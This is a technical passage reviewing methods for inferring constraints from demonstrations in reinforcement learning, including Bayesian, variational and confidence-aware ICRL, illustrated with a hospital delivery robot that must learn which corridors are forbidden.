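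A hard ban is difficult to define in such a world because any move near the corridor might end inside it. McPherson and colleagues use *chance constraints*, which forbid an action if its probability of leading to a dangerous state x exceeds a limit ψ(x). The learner can estimate this limit from the demonstrations. If a porter chose an action with a 3% chance of ending in the corridor, the limit must be at least 3%. The demonstrations are most likely under the lowest limit that permits them, so the method sets the limit to the largest risk that a demonstrator took, unless this would leave some neighboring state with no permitted action.

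A ratio F replaces 1 − Φ. It compares the demonstrator's prospects from the starting point with and without the constraint, and the learner chooses the constraint with the smallest F. When each action has only one possible result, F equals 1 − Φ. McPherson and colleagues calculate F for all candidate constraints in a single backward pass, which takes the same order of computation as the earlier method.

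When actions have uncertain results, however, 1 − F can be larger than the share of runs that would break the constraint, because the calculation takes a geometric mean of F over the possible next states. If an action leads with equal probability to states where F is 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, although half of the nominal runs would satisfy the constraint. Substituting 1 − F for p in (1 − p)^N would therefore be a mistake.

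McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions. They set ψ to 0.25 for every cell. This setting forbids aiming at a dangerous cell but tolerates slipping into one, which happens with a probability of about 1.4% per move. The first few constraints the method inferred greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations. The fifth was still real, but the sixth was a false one on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, and real constraints farther out remained undetected.

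### When the model of the porters is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the assumed reward and β. For the two delivery routes, different values of β give:

| Assumed β (per minute) | Φ if the corridor is 3 minutes slower | Φ if the corridor is 2 minutes faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 73% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 98% |

If the learner assumes that porters are more careless than they are, it expects too many trips along slow routes and treats their absence as evidence of a ban. Suppose the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 0.5. The chance that twenty deliveries all avoid a permitted corridor that is 3 minutes slower is then 38%, but the learner calculates 2%. At a threshold of 0.1, it may forbid the corridor. The opposite mistake makes the learner miss real bans. If the true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it calculates a Φ of 4.7% instead of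 18% and never adds the constraint.

The choice of units can cause the same problem. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of most of their formulas and let the scale of the reward take its place. If an engineer changes the reward from minus minutes to minus seconds without adjusting for the new scale, β effectively becomes 60 times as large. The Φ of the slower corridor falls from 4.7% to below 10^(−78), so the model describes porters who never make a mistake. A baseline model avoids this because it learns the scale from real behavior.

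A wrong reward can do more damage, because it can reverse the ranking of the routes. Suppose the corridor is 2 minutes faster but so cold that porters would accept a 5-minute longer trip to avoid it. To them it is effectively 3 minutes worse, and they use it on 4.7% of deliveries. A learner that counts only time expects them to use it on 88%. If the corridor were allowed, the learner would put the probability of ten deliveries without a corridor trip at less than one in a billion, so it infers that the corridor is forbidden. The true probability is 62%. The learner drops the false constraint once it sees a porter use the corridor, but it needs 62 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing that.

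Porters may also dislike risk. They may avoid a route that is fast on average but occasionally blocked for half an hour. A learner whose model of the porters uses only average travel times would then wrongly infer that the route is forbidden. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of how people perceive risk might describe human experts better.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies such errors in *reward inference*, the related problem of working out what a demonstrator wants. It proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but that under further assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. These theorems don't cover constraints. In the two-route example, Φ changes smoothly with β, but the decision can change abruptly. At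 a threshold of 0.1, the learner may forbid the slower corridor if it assumes β = 0.74 but not if it assumes β = 0.76.

Chou and colleagues handle imperfect demonstrators without assigning a probability to every trajectory. They can assume that a demonstration's objective value is at most 1 + δ times the lowest value any safe trajectory can achieve. They can then conclude that an alternative is unsafe only if its value is less than the demonstration's divided by 1 + δ. If the objective is travel time and δ = 25%, a 10-minute delivery rules out only routes that take less than 8 minutes, so it no longer proves that the 8-minute corridor is forbidden. This inference is more cautious, but as they point out, a large δ may leave little to learn. They can also assign a probability of being unsafe to each alternative with a lower value than the demonstration, which again requires a model of the demonstrator's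 errors.

A method can also infer the reward along with the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) searches for a cost function and a constraint that together make the demonstrations locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The user can supply the form of the constraint, or the method can build it up step by step until it is consistent with the demonstrations. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer each expert's preferences together with the constraints that all the experts share. This could help if some porters hurry while others prefer a quiet route. But when a method has more freedom to attribute a missing behavior to preference, its absence from the demonstrations is weaker evidence that it is forbidden.

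The hospital can partly check its model by comparing the model's predictions with the behavior it observes. In simulation, Stocking and colleagues add up the differences between the predicted and observed shares of runs that enter each of the 100 cells. If the model predicts that 30% of deliveries cross the courtyard and only 2% do, its prediction for the corridor is also doubtful. A good match on the observed routes is reassuring, but this check can't detect a dislike that applies only to the corridor.

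### From a list of constraints to a neural network

Much of ICRL, the field that infers constraints from demonstrations when the reward is known, builds on Scobee and Sastry's method. The method needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removes both requirements by replacing the list of constraints with a neural network. The network outputs a number near 1 for state-action pairs it classifies as permitted and near 0 for those it classifies as forbidden.

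Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, while keeping some randomness in its choices. The second adjusts the network to raise its output for pairs that occur in the demonstrations and lower it for pairs that occur in the policy's runs. The policy thus replaces the calculated nominal model. If the policy keeps driving through the corridor and porters never do, the network gradually learns to forbid the corridor.

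A neural network can also classify everything unseen as forbidden, so Anwar and colleagues add a term to the objective that rewards outputs close to 1. Someone has to choose the strength of this term, as with the KL threshold, and that strength doesn't correspond directly to an error probability. States that neither the porters nor the policy visit don't affect the comparison, so the network's output there depends on how it generalizes from other states.

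According to Liu and colleagues, the network may also mark safe states as forbidden when both the demonstrator and the policy visit them, because the two parts of the comparison push it in opposite directions. Peng and Billard's 2024 method first picks out the policy's most reliable examples of forbidden behavior, then trains the network only on those and the demonstrations.

Many later methods still depend on clean demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests several of them on data in which the expert sometimes breaks the constraint. As the violations increase, the learned policies break the constraint significantly more often and earn less reward within the rules.

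Zhang and colleagues infer constraints without a simulator or recordings of unsafe behavior. They first learn from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then use this model to generate runs close to the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward. They train a neural network to treat these runs as evidence of a constraint. In simulated robot tasks, this recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data sets, and the resulting policies were safer. The method still assumes that the demonstrator would have taken a nearby improvement if it had been allowed, so a porter who ignores a shortcut out of habit can lead it to infer a false constraint.

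The methods described so far produce a single best constraint, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead infer a probability distribution over possible constraints. Later confidence-aware methods let the user choose how certain the learner must be about a constraint before relying on it.

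## The probability that an unseen action is forbidden

A hospital that finds no corridor trips in its log wants to know how likely the corridor is to be forbidden. The formula (1 − p)^n gives only the probability of seeing no trips if the corridor is permitted. To calculate the probability of a ban, the hospital also has to decide how likely a ban was before anyone read the log.

### Applying Bayes' rule

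Stocking and colleagues do this calculation for a single candidate constraint. Let π be the *prior*, the probability that the constraint exists before the learner sees any demonstrations. Let Φ be its violation mass, which comes from the nominal model. If none of N independent demonstrations breaks the constraint, there are two possible explanations:

- The constraint exists. Demonstrators never break it, so a log without violations is certain. The probability of this explanation together with the log is π × 1.
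- The constraint doesn't exist. Each demonstration avoids the behavior by chance with probability 1 − Φ, and all N do so with probability (1 − Φ)^N. The probability of this explanation together with the log is (1 − π)(1 − Φ)^N.

Bayes' rule divides the probability for a ban by the sum of the two:

P(forbidden, given N demonstrations without a violation) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − Φ)^N).

The result is the *posterior*. Suppose one corridor in ten is off limits in similar hospitals, so π = 0.1. If the nominal model predicts that 30% of deliveries would use the corridor, ten deliveries that avoid it raise the probability of a ban to 80%. If the model predicts only 1%, the same ten deliveries raise it to just 11%, and after 300 deliveries it is still only 69%. Other priors give quite different answers:

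| Φ | Deliveries, all avoiding the corridor | Posterior if π = 1% | Posterior if π = 10% | Posterior if π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 26% | 80% | 97% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1% | 11% | 53% |
| 1% | 300 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

For an action with p = 0.01, 299 deliveries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An action still missing after 300 deliveries is 95% likely to be forbidden only if the prior probability of a ban was about 50%, as the last row shows.

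The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a ban divided by the probability of no ban. Each delivery that avoids the corridor multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − Φ). Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule uses the same factor but does not depend on the number of deliveries, whereas in this formula many deliveries can make up for a small Φ. With a prior of π = 0.1, reaching a posterior of 95% takes 15 deliveries if Φ = 30% and 512 if Φ = 1%. If Φ = 0, the posterior stays equal to the prior, because porters with no use for the corridor would avoid it anyway.

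### What can make the posterior wrong

Any error in the nominal model carries over to the posterior. In the earlier example of the slower corridor, a learner that assumed β = 0.5 instead of 1 calculated a Φ of 18% instead of 4.7%. With π = 0.1, after twenty deliveries without a corridor trip, this learner would calculate an 86% probability of a ban, compared with 23% under the correct model.

A learner can allow for such errors by averaging (1 − Φ)^N over several possible values of Φ. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to Φ = 0.3 and 10% to Φ = 0, meaning that porters dislike the corridor too much ever to use it, even if it is allowed. The average then can't fall below 0.1, however long the log is. With π = 0.1, the posterior probability of a ban never rises above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish a ban from a dislike this strong, because porters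 would avoid the corridor in both cases.

The formula also assumes that the recordings are a fair sample of what porters do. If a supervisor kept only the recordings that follow the standard route, corridor trips would be missing whether or not the corridor was open.

### The same inference in language learning

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, rely on the same assumption to explain how children learn which sentences are wrong. English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". A child who thinks "going to" can always contract would expect to hear "gonna" before a place, so its continued absence there is evidence of an exception. Hsu and colleagues weigh this evidence by *minimum description length*, which selects the grammar that minimizes the combined encoding length of the grammar and the sentences heard so far.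 Suppose the exception adds 50 bits to the grammar, and the grammar without it predicts contraction half the time. Each "going to the store" then takes one bit less to encode with the exception, so 50 such sentences offset the added 50 bits. In the posterior formula, this corresponds to Φ = 0.5 and prior odds of 2^(−50), which become even after 50 absences.

The framework estimates how much exposure is needed to learn each of 17 disputed constructions, from a few years to more than a human lifetime. The order of the constructions is more reliable than the number of years, which roughly halves if the child's initial grammar has 200 symbols instead of 100,000. Hsu and colleagues compared the estimates with adults' judgments of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and concluded that the results support this kind of learning.

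Researchers disagree about which sentences count as evidence. *The Retreat from Locative Overgeneralisation Errors* describes two accounts of how children learn that "She poured the cup with water" is wrong. On one account, every use of "pour" strengthens the inference that the sentence is wrong, because the child "would have heard it by now". On the other, only sentences with the same meaning count, such as "She poured water into the cup", while "It's pouring with rain" counts for little or nothing. The hospital must similarly decide whether a delivery made with a working lift is evidence about a corridor that porters need only when the lift is out. Clark and Lappin (2009) assume lower bounds on the probabilities of grammatical strings, so a string's absence is evidence that it is ungrammatical, much as Metelli and colleagues assume a lower bound on the probabilities of an expert's actions.

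### When to treat the action as forbidden

A posterior of 69% does not settle whether the robot should use the corridor, because that also depends on what each error would cost. Let B be the benefit the hospital loses if the robot avoids a permitted corridor, and H the harm if it enters a forbidden one. If the posterior is P, forbidding the corridor has an expected cost of (1 − P)B and permitting it has an expected cost of PH. Forbidding is cheaper when

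P > B / (B + H).

If a missed constraint is 99 times as bad as a false one (H = 99B), the threshold is 1%. With π = 0.1, the posterior starts at 10% and can only rise while the action remains unseen. The robot should therefore forbid every unseen action, even before the first demonstration and however small Φ is. Before any demonstrations, forbidding an action has an expected loss of 0.9B, compared with 9.9B for permitting it.

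Nine out of ten of these initial bans will be false, so the robot will be far too cautious, but its choice is right given the stakes and the prior. Demonstrations can still lift bans by showing that particular actions are permitted. As H grows relative to B, the threshold approaches zero, and the robot becomes about as strict as under Lindner and colleagues' method, which allows only mixtures of demonstrated behavior.

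If the threshold is above the prior, the robot starts by permitting everything and forbids an action only after it has been absent for long enough. For π = 0.1, the rule gives:

| Harm of a missed constraint | Threshold for forbidding | Deliveries before the ban if Φ = 30% | Deliveries before the ban if Φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = B/9 | 90% | 13 | 438 |
| H = B | 50% | 7 | 219 |
| H = 4B | 20% | 3 | 81 |
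| H = 99B | 1% | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the robot becomes stricter about unseen actions as the log grows, so a hospital that chooses one of these settings has to accept that its robot will be most permissive when the log is shortest. The closure rule instead starts by forbidding nearly everything and relaxes with each new demonstration.

B can also change from one delivery to the next. Suppose the posterior is 11%, and the hospital considers a trip through a forbidden corridor as bad as an hour's delay. If the corridor would save 3 minutes, the threshold is 3/63, or about 5%, and the robot should stay out. If the lift is broken and the robot would otherwise wait an hour, the threshold is 50%, and it should go in. A learner that had stored only "forbidden" could not make this distinction. If the ban were certain, the robot would stay out in both cases, because the threshold is below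 100% whenever H is above zero.

### Many candidate constraints at once

The formula is exact for one candidate chosen in advance. Stocking and colleagues apply it to the top-ranked candidate on a list and assume that this candidate is the only possible constraint. This can make the posterior much too high. Suppose none of ten deliveries enters any of ten rooms. The top-ranked room has Φ = 30% and the other nine have Φ = 20%. The hospital believes there is a 90% chance that all ten rooms are open and a 1% chance for each room that it alone is off limits. If the hospital assigns the whole 10% to the top-ranked room, the posterior for that room is 80%. If it keeps the 1% priors and compares all ten rooms, the top-ranked room has a posterior of 17%, the other nine have about 4% each, and there is a 43% chance that all the rooms are open.

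Stocking and colleagues' pendulum experiment measured the ranking of regions rather than these probabilities. They drew 100 random pairs of starting and target states for each of two possible true constraints, and kept 65 trajectories after removing the pairs that the pendulum could not connect in five seconds. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden region typically ranked in the top five of 100. With a suitable time step, the result held when they divided the pendulum's states into 100 to 1,600 cells. A random ranking would put the true region in the top five of 100 only 5% of the time, so the evidence was informative. But a region can rank first and still be more likely open than forbidden, like the top-ranked room in the hospital.

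The researchers hope to use the method on people with lower back pain, to infer which joint positions a patient avoids when standing up. As a first step, they simulated a pendulum whose length could change. After five demonstrations, the two top-ranked regions closely matched the true constraint, even though its edges did not line up with the grid. A doctor deciding on surgery would also need the posterior for those regions and a prior based on how common each impairment is.

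The calculation becomes harder if several constraints can exist together. Consider again the service corridor that porters can reach only through a loading bay, which they have no other reason to enter. Suppose each place has an independent 10% prior of being off limits, and without a ban 30% of deliveries would pass through both. After ten deliveries that avoid them, the posteriors are:

- neither is forbidden: 11%
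- only the bay is forbidden: 42%
- only the corridor is forbidden: 42%
- both are forbidden: 5%

The posterior probability that the corridor is forbidden is 47%, well below the 80% that the formula for a single candidate would give, because a ban on the bay explains the absence equally well. The bay's posterior probability is also 47%, so a robot that applied a 50% threshold to each place separately would permit both. But any corridor trip also passes through the bay, so it has an 89% probability of breaking at least one rule. The robot should therefore calculate the probability that the whole trip breaks a rule.

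The consequences of closing doors interact too. Closing one of two side doors may barely affect the hospital, while closing both could strand the robot, so the best decision about one door depends on the decision about the other.

If its priors are right, a learner with many candidate actions can use each action's posterior without dividing δ by the number of candidates, which the rule of three required. If it forbids 50 actions that each have an 80% posterior probability of being forbidden, it should expect about ten of those constraints to be false.

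The number of combinations to compare grows from four for two places to 2^100, or about 10^30, for 100 places, and each combination changes the routes that the nominal model predicts. As Stocking and colleagues acknowledge, calculating all the probabilities quickly becomes impractical, so later methods approximate them.

### Bayesian ICRL

Papadimitriou and colleagues estimate the posterior by sampling. In their method, *Bayesian ICRL* (BICRL), each candidate is a complete set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them. BICRL uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that move randomly between candidates so that, over a long run, the time spent at each is proportional to its posterior probability. In a typical version, the program proposes a small change to the current candidate, such as reopening one room. It always accepts a change that makes the candidate more probable,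 and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Computing this ratio requires only the two candidates, so the program never has to sum over all 2^100 combinations.

In the corridor and bay example, a long run would spend about 42% of its time on "only the corridor is forbidden" and 5% on "both are forbidden". Liu and colleagues describe two ways to summarize the samples. One is to report the single most probable set, which here would be an arbitrary choice between the bay and the corridor. The other is to average the samples, which gives 47% for each place. A robot that keeps the samples can also calculate the fraction that forbid a planned trip, which gives the 89%.

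BICRL calculates the probability of a demonstration as a product over its steps, so it can learn from partial demonstrations. For example, a camera at the corridor entrance that recorded only which way porters turn would provide useful data. The method can also handle imperfect demonstrators and actions with uncertain results. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produced safer policies. A hierarchical version reduces computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining them.

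The main drawback is that the program has to work out how a demonstrator would behave under every candidate it considers. This limits BICRL mostly to environments with a finite list of states. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a method that uses ranked demonstrations to avoid calculating a new policy at each step. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups from better to worse, and the method looks for constraints under which the better groups score higher by some margin. The paper reports more accurate results than earlier methods, including for constraints of different severity. But the ranking helps with a suspected ban only if some demonstrations violate it, and none in the porters' log do.

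### Variational ICRL

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces *Variational ICRL* (VICRL), which replaces sampling over whole constraint sets with a neural network and can handle continuous states. For each state and action, the network outputs a *Beta distribution* over a feasibility score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as both parameters grow. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. The network's output therefore includes both an estimate of the score and the uncertainty in that estimate.

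Training adjusts the distributions to maximize the expected log-probability of the demonstrations minus the KL divergence from a prior. The KL term discourages the network from moving away from the prior unless doing so helps explain the demonstrations.

Two simplifications make VICRL's posterior less accurate. The method sums the divergence only over state-action pairs in the data, so its estimates for places no run has visited depend on how the network generalizes, whereas an exact posterior there would equal the prior. It also uses a separate distribution for each pair, so it can't represent that a ban on the bay makes a ban on the corridor less likely. If the robot treated the two 47% posteriors as independent, it would estimate the risk of breaking a rule on a corridor trip at 72% instead of 89%.

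The benchmark compares VICRL with several methods that learn a single constraint. One is MECL, a maximum-entropy method based on the neural network approach of Anwar and colleagues. Another is GACL, which turns the learned constraint into a penalty on the reward. Five tasks use simulated robots that must stay out of part of their environment, and two use a simulated highway built from recorded traffic. Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so the demonstrations come from agents trained to obey known ones. The share of 100 test runs that broke the true constraint was:

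| Task | VICRL | MECL | GACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 39% | 73% | 100% |
| Walker robot | 7% | 19% | 0% |
| Swimmer robot | 59% | 88% | 42% |
| Highway, speed limit | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| Highway, minimum distance | 31% | 41% | 19% |

VICRL broke the constraint less often than MECL on six of the seven tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It also earned more reward within the rules on five. GACL had the lowest violation rates on the highway tasks, but its average rewards there were −19 and −17, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL. A policy can therefore have a low violation rate and still perform poorly. VICRL is still far from safe on several tasks, as Papadopoulos and Vouros also found.

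According to the benchmark, VICRL does better partly because its policy must satisfy every constraint sampled from the learned distribution. This requirement includes an implicit judgment about stakes. If each sample were a separate yes-or-no ban, a corridor with an 11% posterior would be forbidden in at least one of 20 samples about 90% of the time, and the robot would avoid it. More samples would make the robot more cautious, much as a higher H does in the decision rule, but an engineer could choose the number of samples without considering H or B.

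In a highway test with both constraints at once, the policies earned much less reward than with either constraint alone, while their violation rates stayed about the same. False constraints may explain some of this loss, but obeying two real constraints is also harder than obeying one. When some demonstrations broke the rules, MECL performed best of the methods tested, so learning a distribution did not make VICRL the most robust to rule-breaking demonstrators.

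All of these scores measure how well a policy performs. They don't test whether the probabilities are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of the actions given an 80% probability of being forbidden are forbidden. A hospital would need to check this before comparing the method's output with B/(B + H).

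## Inferring a constraint at a chosen confidence level

A hospital that decides whether to forbid an action by comparing the expected harm of each mistake has to say how harmful a missed constraint would be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu et al., 2024) instead lets the user choose a *confidence level*, λ. Its method, *confidence-aware ICRL* (CA-ICRL), takes demonstrations and a value of λ, and is supposed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ or higher. At λ = 90%, no more than one inferred constraint in ten should permit something that the true constraint forbids. Bayesian and variational ICRL also learn a distribution over constraints, but neither lets the user set a confidence level.

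### How the method scores a trajectory

CA-ICRL assigns each trajectory τ a feasibility φ(τ) between 0 and 1. In Subramanian and colleagues' example of a car changing lanes, φ(τ) is the share of people who would judge the maneuver safe. CA-ICRL represents the learner's uncertainty about φ(τ) with a Beta distribution, as variational ICRL does for single state-action pairs.

A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration to find the distribution's parameters, a and b. Each comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional counts for and against the trajectory being permitted. The counts in favor add up to a − 1, and the counts against add up to b − 1. More demonstrations can therefore produce larger parameters and so a narrower distribution.

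CA-ICRL's network learns to produce these counts from how similar two trajectories are. The counts would be easy to justify if people had voted. For example, if 18 of 20 nurses called a delivery safe, a learner that began with every value of φ equally likely would end up with Beta(19, 3).

The method then takes a cautious value from the distribution, the 1 − λ quantile, written φ*(τ). According to the distribution, the true φ(τ) is at least this high with probability λ. Training repeats three steps:

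1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit ε. The cost of a trajectory is 1 − φ*(τ).
2. Adjust the network to raise φ* for the demonstrations and lower it for the trajectories that the policy produces.
3. Recalculate φ* at the chosen λ.

(The printed algorithm puts the limit on φ* itself, which would favor infeasible trajectories. This looks like a slip, since the paper elsewhere defines the cost as 1 − φ.)

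### Why less data usually means a stricter constraint

Suppose two hospitals use CA-ICRL, and in both the network gives a trip through the service corridor a mean feasibility of 0.9. The first hospital has little relevant data and gets Beta(9, 1). The second has more and gets Beta(90, 10). A method that used the mean would treat the corridor the same way in both. The quantiles differ:

| Confidence level λ | Quantile used | φ* with less data, Beta(9, 1) | φ* with more data, Beta(90, 10) |
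|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

At λ = 90%, a corridor trip has a cost of 0.23 in the first hospital and 0.14 in the second. If a hallway trip has a cost of 0.02 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the first robot can use the corridor in up to 38% of deliveries and the second in up to 67%. The constraint is soft, so a high λ reduces corridor trips without necessarily banning them. A hospital with a hard rule would have to set the limit close to zero.

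The comparison reverses in the last two rows. At λ = 30%, the method uses the 70% quantile, which is higher for the wider distribution, so the robot with less data uses the corridor more readily. For these two distributions, the reversal occurs at a λ of about 65%. Low values of λ are therefore unsuitable for a user who wants the robot to be more careful when it has less data.

### Asking for more demonstrations

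Subramanian and colleagues also use the method to decide whether a log is long enough. The user chooses λ and a minimum reward for the robot. If the trained policy earns less, the user collects more demonstrations and runs CA-ICRL again. The idea is that a short log gives a very strict constraint and so a low reward, while a longer log allows a looser constraint at the same confidence. A user who can't get more demonstrations can lower λ instead.

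This works if false constraints are keeping the reward down, but a real constraint can have the same effect. Suppose the corridor is closed, and the hospital requires an average delivery time that the robot can reach only by using it. No number of recordings will then produce a correct constraint that lets the robot meet that time, and the procedure can end only if the learner mistakenly treats the corridor as open.

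Repeating the procedure also weakens the confidence level. At λ = 80%, each round has up to a 20% chance of producing a constraint that is too lax, and a lax constraint is more likely to reach the target. If five rounds were independent and only a lax constraint could reach the target, the chance of stopping on a lax constraint would be up to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The real figure is probably lower because successive rounds share most of their data. Still, to guarantee 80% confidence overall using the union bound, the hospital would need 96% confidence in each of the five rounds.

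Reward is also only an indirect measure of false constraints. Falsely closing a corridor does not reduce reward while the visitors' lift works, so the robot can reach its target despite the error. And a robot can miss its target under a perfect constraint because its policy was trained badly.

### Tests in simulation

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the seven robot and highway tasks from the variational ICRL benchmark, adding random noise to the robots' movements. For the robot tasks, they trained an expert on the true constraint and kept only the trajectories that did not break it. They ran every method 50 times.

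At λ = 70%, fewer than 30% of CA-ICRL's trajectories broke the true constraint on four of the five robot tasks. The exception was Biased Pendulum, where a cart has to balance a pole but earns more reward for moving toward a forbidden area. Even there, CA-ICRL broke the constraint less often than the four methods it was compared with, including variational ICRL. It also had lower violation rates and higher rewards than the others on the highway tasks. Most of the differences were statistically significant, and nearly all the exceptions were in Biased Pendulum.

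The more cautious method, CA-ICRL, also earned more reward. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the other methods start with poor constraints, pursue reward aggressively and later have to unlearn this behavior, while CA-ICRL has less to correct because it starts out cautious.

Three further experiments used Blocked Walker, in which a two-legged robot must not go too far backward:

- With 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at λ = 80%, the violation rate fell below 20% each time, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The results were similar on the other robot tasks, except that violations stayed high in Biased Pendulum.
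- With 150 demonstrations and λ set to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, both violations and reward fell as λ rose.
- At λ = 80%, raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 increased the number of demonstrations the method needed.

Performance with as many as 20,000 demonstrations was only slightly better than with 300. Large sets of demonstrations also require a lot of computation, because the network compares every trajectory from the policy with every demonstration. The robot experiments took about 80 hours on average on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

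### Confidence is not a violation rate

Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with a confidence level of 70%, but the two numbers measure different things. Suppose CA-ICRL wrongly permits the corridor for 30% of the logs it could have received, and the robot then uses the corridor in 5% of deliveries. The confidence is 70%, but the violation rate averaged over logs is 1.5%. Or suppose the inferred boundary is always a centimeter too permissive, in a place the robot rarely visits. The confidence is then zero, because the constraint is never strict enough, but the violation rate is also close to zero.

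If the constraint is strict enough with probability 70% and the policy obeys it perfectly, the average violation rate can't exceed 30%. So in Biased Pendulum, the constraint was too lax too often or the policy failed to obey it, but the result doesn't show which. The low rates on the other tasks are consistent with the claimed confidence but don't confirm it. The check is especially weak at λ = 30%, where any violation rate up to 70% would pass.

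Researchers can test the confidence level directly in simulation, where the true constraint is known. They would draw many new sets of demonstrations, infer a constraint from each, and count how often the inferred constraint forbids everything the true one forbids. With 50 sets and a true share of 70%, the measured share would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a badly wrong confidence level.

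The quantile is also meant to ensure that φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ) with probability λ only for a given τ, but the constraint is strict enough only if this inequality holds for every τ at once. If errors on 50 routes were independent and λ = 70%, the chance that it holds for all of them would be 0.7^50, or about 2 in 100 million. Errors on similar routes tend to occur together, so the real probability could be much higher, but the method doesn't calculate it. Using the union bound to guarantee 70% confidence across all 50 routes would require 99.4% confidence for each one.

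Even for a single trajectory, the stated probability depends on the width of the Beta distribution. The training objective doesn't make this width match the actual chance of error, and no theorem shows that it does. The network adds up a count for each demonstration, so a log that listed every delivery twice would roughly double the counts without adding any evidence. Twenty deliveries on one day with a broken lift would also raise the counts by more than the evidence justifies.

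The calibration test by Subramanian and colleagues covers part of this. They simulated 500 trajectories, half feasible, and compared the network's probabilities with how often its classifications were right. CA-ICRL had a smaller calibration error than variational ICRL on four robot tasks and a similar one on Biased Pendulum. This is evidence about the feasibility scores but not about λ. The calibration also depends on the even split. If a score of 0.8 is correct when half the candidates are feasible, the odds of feasibility are 4 to 1. If nine in ten candidates were feasible, the same evidence would give odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

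Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a policy with no violations. They also assume a known reward, a simulator for training and experts who never make mistakes.

The trade-off between the two errors also remains at a high λ. With p = 0.01 and 100 deliveries, a rule that relies only on absence and detects a real ban 90% of the time must forbid a permitted corridor at least 33% of the time.

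### Separating noise from missing data

CA-ICRL uses λ to deal with a shortage of demonstrations. But a robot can also break a rule it has learned correctly, for example because its wheels slip. In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) treat these two problems separately. They call the randomness of the world *aleatoric uncertainty* and the lack of data *epistemic uncertainty*, and more demonstrations reduce only the latter.

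For the first, UAICRL predicts the distribution of a run's total cost and limits the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a trolley that passes close to the forbidden corridor slips into it in 4% of runs, and each slip has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.1. The average over the worst quarter of runs is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, which exceeds the limit, so the trolley has to keep a greater distance.

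For the second, UAICRL uses *mutual information* to measure how much several randomized versions of the constraint network disagree. If half of them give a corridor trip a 95% chance of being permitted and half give it 5%, the average is 50%, the same as if all of them gave it 50%. The mutual information is 0.71 bits in the first case and zero in the second. In the first case, but not the second, learning whether the trip is permitted would show which versions of the network were right.

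To reduce this disagreement, UAICRL generates extra runs that resemble the recorded ones and adds them to the training data. In Xu and Liu's grid test, this removed some of the false constraints that an earlier neural-network method had inferred. But the generated runs contain no new observations of the porters. The generator of "expert" runs is trained with a reward that depends only on whether a run ends where a recorded one did, which doesn't rule out a forbidden detour. A generated delivery that cut through the corridor and reached the right ward would enter the data as permitted.

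Xu and Liu compared the methods on three grids in which a random move replaced the agent's own choice 1% of the time. UAICRL broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, and variational ICRL in 35%, 33% and 45%. UAICRL also earned more reward on all three grids. In another experiment they gave every agent the true constraint, so any remaining violations came from the policy, not the inference. Limiting the worst outcomes usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average, though it sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. The same test on Biased Pendulum would help show whether CA-ICRL's policy or its inference failed there.

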